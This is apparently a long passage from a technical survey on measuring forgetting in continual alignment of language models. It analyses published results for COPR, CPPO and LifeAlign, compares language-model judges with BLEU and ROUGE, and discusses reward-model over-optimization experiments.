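COPR (continual optimal policy regularization), a later method with the same first author, trains the policy without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it calculates the relative probabilities an ideal policy would give the available responses, and trains the policy to match them. It stores these targets for a few old examples and penalizes the policy for moving away from them. Fixing the targets is meant to avoid the overfitting that repeated replay can cause with DPO.

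Zhang and colleagues tested COPR on TIL-HF (task-incremental learning for human feedback), the sequence of questions, summaries and film reviews used as the example above. The policy is Llama-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Each task has 1,000 test prompts and its own evaluator: SteamSHP for answers, a GPT-J reward model for summaries and DistilBERT for film reviews. The table gives the scores after all three stages, taken from the version of the paper in the 2025 Findings of the ACL.

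| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, in order | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.720 | −0.043 |
| Supervised with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | −0.013 |
| RRHF with replay | 0.808 | 0.727 | 0.641 | 0.725 | −0.011 |
| SPIN with replay | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.642 | 0.755 | −0.033 |
| DPO with replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | −0.024 |
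| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | −0.031 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | −0.019 |
| Retrained with RLHF | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | | |

The supervised methods imitate the preferred responses and ignore the rejected ones. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and SPIN trains the policy to prefer human responses to its own. The table leaves out five other methods, all with lower averages than DPO with replay. The published average for plain supervised training is 0.720, but the mean of its three scores is 0.708.

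COPR has the best average of the methods that do not retrain, and it comes close to retraining. By BWT, however, the best method is RRHF with replay, even though it has one of the lowest averages. RRHF trains on a pair of responses only while the policy gives the rejected one the higher probability:

loss = max(0, log probability of rejected − log probability of chosen)

Once the policy ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, this loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that this prevents overfitting to the replayed examples but also stops the policy from learning stronger preferences. If they are right, RRHF's limited learning is part of the reason it forgets little.

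The published averages contain more than this. Three entries are missing from RRHF's score table: a(1,1), a(2,1) and a(2,2). Its BWT (−0.011), forgetting measure (0.018) and average incremental accuracy (0.791) give three equations for them, and the solution is approximately:

| Checkpoint | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.86 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | |
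| After task 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

If the published figures follow their definitions, RRHF's score on questions fell by about 0.05 from its initial level and by almost 0.07 from its peak, while its score on summaries rose by about 0.03. BWT averages the loss and the gain, so RRHF showed the least forgetting by this measure even though it lost a good deal on the first task.

The same equations only partly determine COPR's entries. They imply that its score on questions started at about 0.91 or higher and so fell by roughly 0.05 or more, while its score on summaries rose slightly. The average loss of 0.019 also hides this difference, and it combines changes on two different evaluators' scales.

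In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, the BWT of an earlier version of COPR varied with the order of the tasks. It was −0.029 in the usual order, −0.049 when summaries came first and film reviews last, and −0.006 when film reviews came first and questions last. The final averages varied less, from 0.762 to 0.784. In the order that began with film reviews, the forgetting measure was 0.030, which implies that the score on film reviews rose by about 0.05 during the second stage and then fell back. A ranking of methods by BWT in one task order may not hold in another.

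The amount of replay also had an uneven effect. With 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the old data, BWT was −0.041, −0.022, −0.029 and −0.019. More replay should not cause more forgetting, so the worse result at 5% than at 2% suggests that experiments vary more than the reported spreads of about ±0.003 imply. The preprint's training curves also show scores on earlier tasks dropping sharply just after each change of task, much like the temporary collapses in factual recall.

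That earlier version of COPR forgot slightly more than DPO with replay (a BWT of −0.029 against −0.024), but it still finished ahead on all three tasks because it had learned more to begin with. The 2025 version changed both the training loss and the way it assigns rewards, and forgetting fell to 0.019. Without the part of the training that imitates the preferred response, forgetting fell slightly further, to 0.017, but the average score also fell. Zhang and colleagues attribute this further drop in forgetting to weaker learning of each new task.

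### CPPO on distinct and similar tasks

CPPO ranks near the middle on TIL-HF, with a lower average than DPO with replay and more forgetting. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reward model, which trains on answers, summaries and film reviews in turn and forgets some of what it learned, so the policy then learns from a faulty reward. CPPO is designed to work without old data, whereas DPO, RRHF and SPIN replayed 5% of it, so the methods differ in their access to old data as well as in their algorithms.

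CPPO does better on a sequence of similar tasks called DIL-HF (domain-incremental learning for human feedback), which uses the three groups of subjects from the SHP dataset. To make the sequence hard, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on each of the 18 subjects and tested each one on all the others. They then grouped the subjects so that a model trained on one group would make large errors on another.

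| Method | Average | BWT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with replay | 0.858 ± 0.022 | −0.021 ± 0.015 |
| PPO | 0.874 ± 0.043 | −0.017 ± 0.035 |
| COPR | 0.877 ± 0.010 | −0.001 ± 0.011 |
| Retrained with RLHF | 0.879 ± 0.049 | −0.0004 ± 0.019 |
| CPPO | 0.890 ± 0.042 | −0.013 ± 0.030 |

CPPO has the highest average, but its lead is much smaller than the spread between runs. It improved on old tasks in the Reddit experiment, but with Llama-7B as the policy and SteamSHP as the evaluator, its scores on old tasks fall slightly, as PPO's do. The policy, the data and the evaluator all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The COPR paper takes its CPPO results from the CPPO paper, so they are not an independent replication.

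Even PPO lost only 0.017, although the researchers had chosen the groups to be difficult. Perhaps there was little conflict between good answers about baking and physics, at least for a policy of this size. SteamSHP could also have missed some of the loss. It learned from all 18 subjects together, but its overall accuracy does not show whether it can detect a small decline in answers about medicine or law.

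### GPT-4 and human checks on COPR

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are not comprehensive, so they added assessments by GPT-4 and by people. These assessments compared COPR with DPO and the datasets' preferred responses in the 2024 preprint, and with DPO and RRHF in the 2025 version. COPR did best in both versions, and DPO was especially weak on coherence, a criterion that covers repeated words and strange characters.

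Other measurements support the finding about DPO. In its output, 42% of pairs of neighbouring words were distinct, compared with 66% for COPR and 69% for human text. The figure for RRHF was 50%, yet the reward models scored DPO above RRHF on all three tasks. A reward model that scores one response at a time cannot detect that a policy's responses have become alike.

GPT-4's scores can also be unreliable. In one example, COPR had to finish a positive review of *The Dead*, John Huston's last film. GPT-4 gave the continuation an average score of 4.75 out of 5, even though it called the film his next one and expressed regret that he made it.

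The human assessment is harder to weigh because both versions of the paper state that it was modified based on GPT-4's results, which is ambiguous. If the raters started from GPT-4's scores, the wins they changed to ties were real corrections, but they may have left other scores alone because they were reluctant to interfere. The statement could also mean that the researchers adapted the procedure they had used with GPT-4 and that the raters judged the responses afresh, in which case their agreement with GPT-4 would carry much more weight. The word "results" fits the first reading better. The 2025 paper doesn't give the number of raters or their instructions, which might have settled the question.

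All three measures favour COPR over DPO, and Zhang and colleagues conclude in the preprint that this agreement shows their reward models measure human preferences accurately. The evidence is narrower than that conclusion because the comparisons appear to cover only the final policies. Nobody seems to have rated the answers that COPR gave right after the first task, when its score on questions was probably at its highest, so neither GPT-4 nor people have checked the later fall that the reward scores imply.

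### Margins on fixed pairs

In their two-stage experiments, Bhandari and colleagues used the policy's own probabilities for fixed pairs of responses instead of a separate evaluator. For each test pair, they calculated the implicit reward margin:

margin = β × [ log(p(chosen) / p(rejected)) − log(p₀(chosen) / p₀(rejected)) ]

Here p is the policy's probability for a response, p₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant, set to 0.3 for the HH-RLHF data. A positive margin means training has moved the policy towards the chosen response. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so the original model scores 50% by definition.

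The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets, each with two objectives that they tried in both orders. The table shows what happened to the first objective in the six orders that the earlier examples did not cover.

| Dataset and order | Accuracy, stage 1 to 2 | Margin, stage 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% to 61.4% | 0.93 to 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% to 55.4% | 0.73 to 0.23 |
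| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% to 80.1% | 4.05 to 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% to 57.0% | 0.93 to 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% to 95.9% | 14.07 to 16.93 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% to 84.1% | 5.33 to 13.11 |

A margin of 0.93 with β = 0.3 means that, for a typical pair, training has made the chosen response about 22 times more probable relative to the rejected one. After the second stage on HH-RLHF, the margin was 0.71, which corresponds to a factor of about 11. The margin for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF was much larger, at 14 after the first stage, and later training on helpfulness did not reduce it. From results like these, Bhandari and colleagues concluded that later training does not harm earlier preferences uniformly.

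Training for harmlessness on HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, below the original model's, before the policy had been trained for helpfulness. Training for helpfulness in the second stage then raised it to 57.8%, compared with 66.1% for a policy trained for helpfulness first. BWT does not capture this initial loss because it counts only tasks that the policy has already learned.

For individual pairs, the researchers calculated the margin differently, as the average log probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which reduces the influence of length. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved. The largest losses were among the quarter of pairs on which the policy had been most confident. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because pairs selected for unusually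 high margins have more room to fall. But on UltraFeedback the most confident pairs gained the most, which regression to the mean can't explain.

Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the two objectives conflicted. At several points in the second stage, they calculated each objective's gradient (the direction in which training would change the weights) and the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of −1 would mean direct opposition, and 0 would mean that a small step towards the new objective leaves the old one unaffected. All eight cosines were between −0.007 and 0.028. The weight changes made in the second stage were also nearly at right angles to those made in the first.

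The researchers take this as a sign that direct conflict is not the main cause of forgetting, and point instead to drift or differences in signal strength. They call the evidence suggestive. It covers only the roughly 1% of parameters they trained, and they computed each old-task gradient from one fixed batch of examples. Also, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space of 84 million dimensions, and a slight opposition could still add up over the 281 training steps of a stage.

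A wider margin on fixed pairs may not mean better answers, because the margin depends only on the ratio of two probabilities, and both may be extremely small. Suppose the log probability of a chosen answer falls from −100 to −110 during training, while that of the rejected answer falls from −105 to −125. The gap grows from 5 to 15, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less probable. The policy has shifted towards other answers, which are not in the test and may be better or worse than both.

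The COPR experiments suggest that this matters in practice. As training moved on to new tasks, DPO with replay kept widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in its store of old examples. Those pairs alone would suggest that it had retained its old preferences very well. But the answers it generated scored lower than COPR's and were less varied. The stored pairs were part of its training data, so new test pairs might have shown a smaller effect.

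To find out whether a wider margin goes with better answers, researchers would have to sample each checkpoint's responses to the same prompts. A person or an automated evaluator would then have to judge those responses, which would reintroduce evaluator error.

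## Continual-alignment experiments scored by language-model judges

In the COPR experiments, GPT-4 assessed only the final policies. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model judge after every stage of training. Its scores fill the whole score table, so BWT is calculated from them as well as from BLEU and ROUGE.

### Six tasks and six sets of instructions

The policy is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions. It learned six tasks one after another, each by supervised training on good responses followed by DPO.

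| Task | Dataset | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capybara-Preferences | Following general instructions helpfully and accurately |
| 2 | HC3 | Correctness and depth next to a human-written answer |
| 3 | HH-RLHF, harmless part | Refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones |
| 4 | HH-RLHF, helpful part | Helpfulness, with very low scores for harmful content |
| 5 | Safe-RLHF | Helpfulness under a strict safety rule |
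| 6 | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers to questions that invite a misconception |

The extended version of the paper, *LifeAlign* (2025), prints the judge's instructions. The judge, a large general model called DeepSeek-V3-0324, rates each response from 1 to 10, using a separate scale for each task. On the harmlessness task, a plain refusal of a harmful request scores 8 and a refusal of a safe one scores 1. On TruthfulQA, admitting ignorance scores 5 and confidently stating a known falsehood scores 2.

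The judge also sees a reference answer, presumably the same one that BLEU and ROUGE use, so the three measures are not fully independent. Li and colleagues argue that the structured instructions make the judgements consistent and reliable, but they report no comparison with human raters.

The published scores are percentages, with no explanation of how the ratings were converted. Every TruthfulQA score equals a whole number divided by 83 and multiplied by ten, which is what ten times the average rating over 83 prompts would produce. If the other tasks use the same conversion, the lowest possible score is 10, and a fall of 18 means that the average rating dropped by 1.8 points.

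### Agreement at the top, disagreement below

The LifeAlign method changes sequential training in three ways. It replays some old examples. It also multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by (1 − σ(r))², where r is the policy's implicit reward margin, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a large margin have little further effect. A pair with a margin of zero gets a weight of a quarter, and a pair that the policy ranks incorrectly by a large margin keeps almost its full weight. After each stage, the method discards the weakest components of the weight update and halves the part that overlaps with earlier updates.

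The paper compares LifeAlign with seven other methods. GEM (gradient episodic memory, from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) blocks updates that would raise the loss on stored examples. O-LoRA trains a small set of added weights for each task and keeps each set at right angles to the earlier ones. L2P leaves the model unchanged and learns short prompts to place before the input.

The "When learned" column in the table below gives the judge score on each task right after the model learned it, averaged over tasks. The paper doesn't report this value, so it was calculated from the final average and BWT with the equation for average learning accuracy.

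| Method | BWT, judge | BWT, ROUGE-L | BWT, BLEU-4 | Judge: when learned | Judge: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 3.26 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| LifeAlign | 1.31 | 1.39 | 0.02 | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Replay | −6.66 | −0.42 | −6.29 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Sequential training | −9.21 | −11.82 | −19.06 | 47.4 | 39.7 |
| CPPO | −10.20 | −4.15 | −10.85 | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| GEM | −10.47 | −9.10 | −16.14 | 53.9 | 45.2 |
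| EWC | −11.82 | −4.21 | −10.22 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| O-LoRA | −18.28 | −1.93 | −11.16 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

L2P shows the least forgetting on all three measures (the language-model judge, ROUGE and BLEU), followed by LifeAlign and then replay. The rankings of the other five methods differ by measure. Among these five, the judge's scores show the least forgetting in plain sequential training, which ranks last on both ROUGE and BLEU, and the most in O-LoRA, which ranks first on ROUGE.

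Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. Over these five methods, it is −0.7 between the judge and ROUGE, −0.5 between the judge and BLEU, and 0.6 between the two overlap measures. Over all eight methods, the judge's correlation with each overlap measure is about 0.6, because the top three are the same under all three measures.

Five methods are very few for estimating a correlation. Two random rankings of five methods would be at least as opposed as the judge's and ROUGE's about 12% of the time, and at least as opposed as the judge's and BLEU's about 22% of the time. Four of the five judge scores are also within 2.6 points of one another, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

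The figures for sequential training are also inconsistent, which makes the near-reversal of the rankings fragile. Its six final task scores in the appendix average 44.5, but the published average is 39.7. If the lower average is right, and Li and colleagues calculated BWT from the higher task scores, sequential training's BWT would be about −15. It would then fall from first to fourth of the five, and the correlations would become −0.1 with ROUGE and 0.3 with BLEU.

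The disagreement about O-LoRA does not depend on this. O-LoRA's results also contain a misprint, but it does not affect BWT. The main results give its final ROUGE score as 6.83, while its task scores average 16.83. The misprint lowers its published average over the three measures from 26.8 to 23.5, which moves it from third place to sixth.

### How much the judge thought there was to lose

Much of O-LoRA's forgetting under the judge comes from its high starting scores. The judge gave its responses an average of 63.9 right after it learned each task, above the 54.8 for separate models trained on one task each and the 57.0 for a model trained on all six together. After losing 18 points per old task, O-LoRA still finished third of the eight by final judge score. By ROUGE, it scored about 18 right after learning, against 27 for the separate models, so its score had less room to fall.

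One possible reason is that O-LoRA's restrictions kept the policy close to the original Qwen, whose answers DeepSeek may have rated above those in the training data. Later tasks would then have reduced a quality that Qwen already had before training, rather than one it learned from the first tasks. A score for Qwen before training would help to test this, but the results do not include one.

The harmlessness scores also suggest that the judge's standard differs from the dataset's. A model trained on harmlessness alone scored 45.8, far below the 80 that a plain refusal of a harmful request would earn. The sequentially trained model scored 50.2 on the same task, with about half the word overlap. The later safety data may have improved its refusals. But a policy could also score higher because it had forgotten what it learned from the crowdworkers' preferred responses, and that forgetting would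 then appear as an improvement in harmlessness.

L2P has the best backward transfer (BWT) by every measure but the lowest final judge score, because it learned so little. It averages 2.8 out of 10 on TruthfulQA, which on the judge's scale falls between stating a falsehood outright and strongly implying one.

### Three explanations for a split

The measures differ most clearly for CPPO with Mistral-7B as the policy, where backward transfer (BWT) is +0.04 by the judge, −4.83 by ROUGE and −9.86 by BLEU. With Llama-3.1-8B, all three measures show substantial forgetting (−7.77, −6.82 and −13.80, respectively). CPPO on Mistral has a better judge BWT than LifeAlign (−1.74), although LifeAlign's final judge score is 13 points higher.

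The Mistral result could mean that CPPO's wording changed while its quality stayed the same. The most likely change is in length. The last task was TruthfulQA, whose answers are typically a sentence long, and a policy trained on it may start to answer everything briefly. BLEU's penalty for short output multiplies the score by

exp(1 − reference length / output length)

BLEU penalizes short answers, so one a quarter as long as its reference keeps only exp(−3), or about 5%, of its score, however well its words match. On HC3, where the human answers can be long, a separately trained Qwen model scores 22.8 BLEU. Cutting its answers to a quarter of the reference length could reduce that to about 1.1. Sequential training, GEM and CPPO all finish with BLEU scores between 0.5 and 0.6 on HC3. Their judge scores are proportionally much closer to the separate model's, at 33 to 38 against 53.

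Li and colleagues also trained Qwen on the tasks in reverse order, with TruthfulQA first. On the judge's scores, CPPO's BWT improved from −10.20 to −5.64 and replay's from −6.66 to −3.41. This fits the idea that ending on short answers causes much of the drop in scores, but reversing the order changes the rest of the sequence too.

Quality can also fall while the wording hardly changes. If a policy drops the word "not" from a statement that a medicine is not safe for children, overlap scores will barely move, but a judge with access to the correct answer should detect the error. Such errors might explain O-LoRA's large judge loss and small ROUGE loss, although its BLEU score fell by 11 points, so its wording cannot have stayed very close to what it was.

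The remaining explanation is that the responses are equally good before and after, but the judge's error has changed. DeepSeek might mark a short answer down for lacking depth when the user would have been satisfied with it. It could equally overrate a short answer because it contains less to criticize, which would hide a real loss.

The published averages are compatible with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to save each policy's responses to the same prompts right after a task and at the end of training. Average lengths would show whether the policy had started to answer briefly. People could then compare each pair of responses without knowing which came first. If they had no preference but BLEU fell, the wording had changed without affecting quality. If they preferred the earlier responses but ROUGE stayed level, quality had declined in a way that ROUGE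 did not measure. If they disagreed with the judge about whether the responses had improved or worsened, the judge would probably be wrong, especially if the disagreement grew with the change in length.

The measures agree better when the methods being compared are similar. Li and colleagues removed LifeAlign's weighted loss and its treatment of the weight updates, separately and together, but kept replay. The judge and BLEU ranked the four versions in the same order. BWT from the judge's scores was −7.02 with neither component, −4.47 with the weighted loss alone, −0.01 with the treated updates alone and 1.31 with both. ROUGE swapped the two middle versions, which differed by only half a point on that measure. Perhaps these versions changed the policy's style in much the same way, so the evaluators' errors largely cancelled.

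### A win rate of zero

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much models forget under supervised training and under reinforcement learning. Most of its tests have answers a program can check, but an appendix uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A judge compares the model's response to each instruction with GPT-4's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the model won before and after training on one of three tasks.

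| Model and training task | Before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: precise instructions | 41.6 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: general knowledge | 41.6 | 11.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Countdown | 41.6 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: precise instructions | 36.5 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: general knowledge | 36.5 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: Countdown | 36.5 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

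In Countdown, the model has to combine a list of numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The supervised version of Llama learned from correct solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own attempts and got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Both starting models had already been aligned, so AlpacaEval measures the conversational quality they had gained from that training.

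The gap between 0.0 and 42.0 is too large for a judge's stylistic preferences to explain. Reinforcement learning also taught Llama the new task better, raising its Countdown accuracy by 60 points compared with 26, so learning less does not explain why it forgot less. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own current responses. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases, and supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model regenerated the training responses in every pass through the data.

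It is less clear whether Llama lost the ability to write a coherent reply or still had it but answered in the Countdown format. The Countdown prompt asks the model to think and then return its final answer in a fixed format. After two passes through 10,000 such examples, Llama may have answered a request for a birthday message with an equation or an empty answer field, even if it could still write the message. It would lose every comparison in either case, so the win rate would be the same.

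Supervised training on general knowledge lowered Llama's accuracy on the tasks it was not trained on by 38.5 points on average, slightly more than the 36.4 points for Countdown. Yet the knowledge-trained model still won 11.6% of its comparisons. The two averages cover slightly different tasks, but they suggest that training on Countdown affected conversation beyond the general damage. A change of format could explain this, but accuracy can also fall when only the format has changed, so the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm it.

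Researchers would probably learn more from reading twenty of the responses than from either score. If the responses were well written but in the wrong form, researchers could add an instruction to reply in ordinary prose and run the test again. Briefly retraining the model on a few conversations, as in the tests for spurious forgetting, would show how easily the ability comes back. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored forgotten abilities, but they do not report trying either.

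A win rate against a strong fixed opponent is also a poor measure of the size of a loss when the rate is near zero. A model whose answers are always slightly worse than GPT-4's and a model that writes nonsense would both score zero. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the same 805 instructions but compares each aligned model with its own starting model. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the two responses without their sources and is instructed not to favour one merely for its length. Without position bias, a score of 50% means that the judge finds no overall change. To measure forgetting, the natural opponent would be the checkpoint from right after the old task, because the judge would then assess the change directly.

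Average ratings have the opposite weakness, since methods often score too closely to tell apart. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) trains models to follow a user's latest preference when it conflicts with an earlier one. It checks for forgetting with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a judge rates out of 10. The new method averaged 6.67, and three alternatives ranged from 6.53 to 6.79. If ratings vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 2, each average has a standard error of about 0.22, nearly as large as the whole range. The paper treats the new method's similar score to standard DPO as evidence that it avoids catastrophic forgetting. But all the trained versions scored below the model they started from, so the similarity shows only that the new method loses about as much as DPO.

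### When the judge chooses the training data

A judge can also be used to select a policy's training data, in which case its mistakes affect the policy as well as the score. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in a simulated online store called WebShop. The model attempted 30 shopping tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, together with some recent ones. Kongsilp varied the judge and, without using a judge for the evaluation, scored the model on how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 held-out tasks.

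When the model trained on true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. A version that also received the user's reaction fell from 45 to 23. In separate year-long runs, this version peaked at 52 and ended at 5. Between 17% and 47% of the attempts that the self-judging models accepted were failures. The self-judging models also got retries, which the model trained on true outcomes did not, so the judge may not explain the entire gap in scores.

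Kongsilp then tried a separate, frozen judge that was given only the request and the user's reaction. Freezing it kept its accuracy steady, with the first version classifying 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions correctly at the start and 82.8% two weeks later. The second version faced more realistic simulated users, some of whom thanked the model warmly for trying and then left without buying anything. It classified some of these thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified only 1.0% of polite complaints and departures as success, compared with 15.8% for the second. Four of its five runs stayed near the true-outcome judge for two weeks, but by day 60 the average had dropped to 15, for unclear reasons.

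Over 97 two-week runs, the share of failures among the accepted attempts had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Kongsilp points out that this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is a better test, since all the runs began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a frozen judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from any attempt.

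Nearly everything the model gained in training, or lost in the collapse, was the habit of completing a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training with the true outcome as judge, it did so on 99%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before (63 out of 100, against 67). The collapsed models bought something on only 4%. Kongsilp found this pattern in the logs of individual steps, and it would not have been visible from the score alone. Similar logs could show why Llama's win rate was zero.

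In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. The frozen judge correctly recognised their thanks, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Training with this judge lowered the share of test tasks that a larger, 1.7-billion-parameter model completed from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. About three quarters of the correct examples used in that training concerned airlines. The model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone-support tasks, which it was not trained on. These figures are averages of three runs on 20 to 40 tasks per subject, so only the larger changes are meaningful.

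## Controlled tests of reward models as measures

Every reward model gives high scores to some poor responses, and training a policy against it makes those responses more probable along with the good ones. Kongsilp's shopping models similarly learned from failed attempts that their judge had accepted. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. The same scoring errors can mislead anyone who uses the reward model to measure forgetting.

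Observing over-optimization directly would require people to rate responses from many checkpoints, with enough ratings at each to detect small changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

### A reward model in place of people

The "gold" model has 6 billion parameters, and the experiment treats its scores as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with both that proxy and the gold model.

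They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy itself doesn't change. It writes n responses to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. Both methods move the responses away from those of the starting policy, and the researchers measured the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n sampling, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the average gain in gold score over the starting policy followed these curves:

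best-of-n sampling: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much optimization improves quality at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

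The example below uses made-up values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 0.9 for each unit of d. The real proxy scores rose roughly this way.

| Responses per prompt | d | Gain by proxy | Gain by gold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.85 | 0.53 |

As the number of responses increases from 100 to 60,000, the proxy score rises by 1.14 while the gold score falls by 0.27. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example. In reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

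One of the paper's prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. With a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. Scores for single prompts don't follow the smooth curve, however. With 30,000 responses, the proxy picked an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

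Random error alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Responses that score two points above average on the proxy would then average one point above average on the gold score, so choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still help, though only half as much as it appears to. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must make systematic errors on responses unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better.

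Penalizing KL divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, although the researchers suspect this depends on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also took a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the responses and to make them worse, so reward models don't become unreliable at one fixed divergence.

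The main weakness of the design is that it uses a model instead of people as the gold standard. The gold and proxy models are all versions of GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep the results from carrying over to real settings. If the gold model shares some of a proxy's errors, human ratings could start to fall before the gold score does. The design also leaves out cases in which human labels fail to reflect what people want.

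### DPO and newer reward models

DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same preference pairs. Instead of a gold score, they used the win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

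With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policies with the most freedom to move did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. The largest model showed little or no decline with IPO. GPT-4 judged the responses, so its biases could have affected the shape of these curves.

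Rafailov and colleagues also compared win rates with the policy's accuracy on fixed preference pairs, calculated from its own probabilities. They found no discernible relationship among models of the same size. This adds to the doubts about the fixed-pair measures that Bhandari and colleagues used.

More recent experiments use larger and more varied reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses as its reward model a language model with 4 billion parameters that can reason before it gives a verdict. The paper reports that a policy trained against a specially trained version of this model peaked at a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses, and then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against the off-the-shelf version peaked lower but was at 542 at step 460, so which reward model is better depends on when training stops.

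*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the peak by only about a quarter. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments selected or reweighted stored responses and did not train any policies.

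According to the theory in the same paper, the divergence that a reward model can support grows only with the logarithm of its training data. In continual alignment, the policy keeps moving in later stages, but usually no one collects new comparisons for the first task. The old reward model may therefore become less reliable with each stage. But training on other tasks doesn't target that model's errors, so the policy may be able to move further than the theory suggests before the model becomes unreliable.

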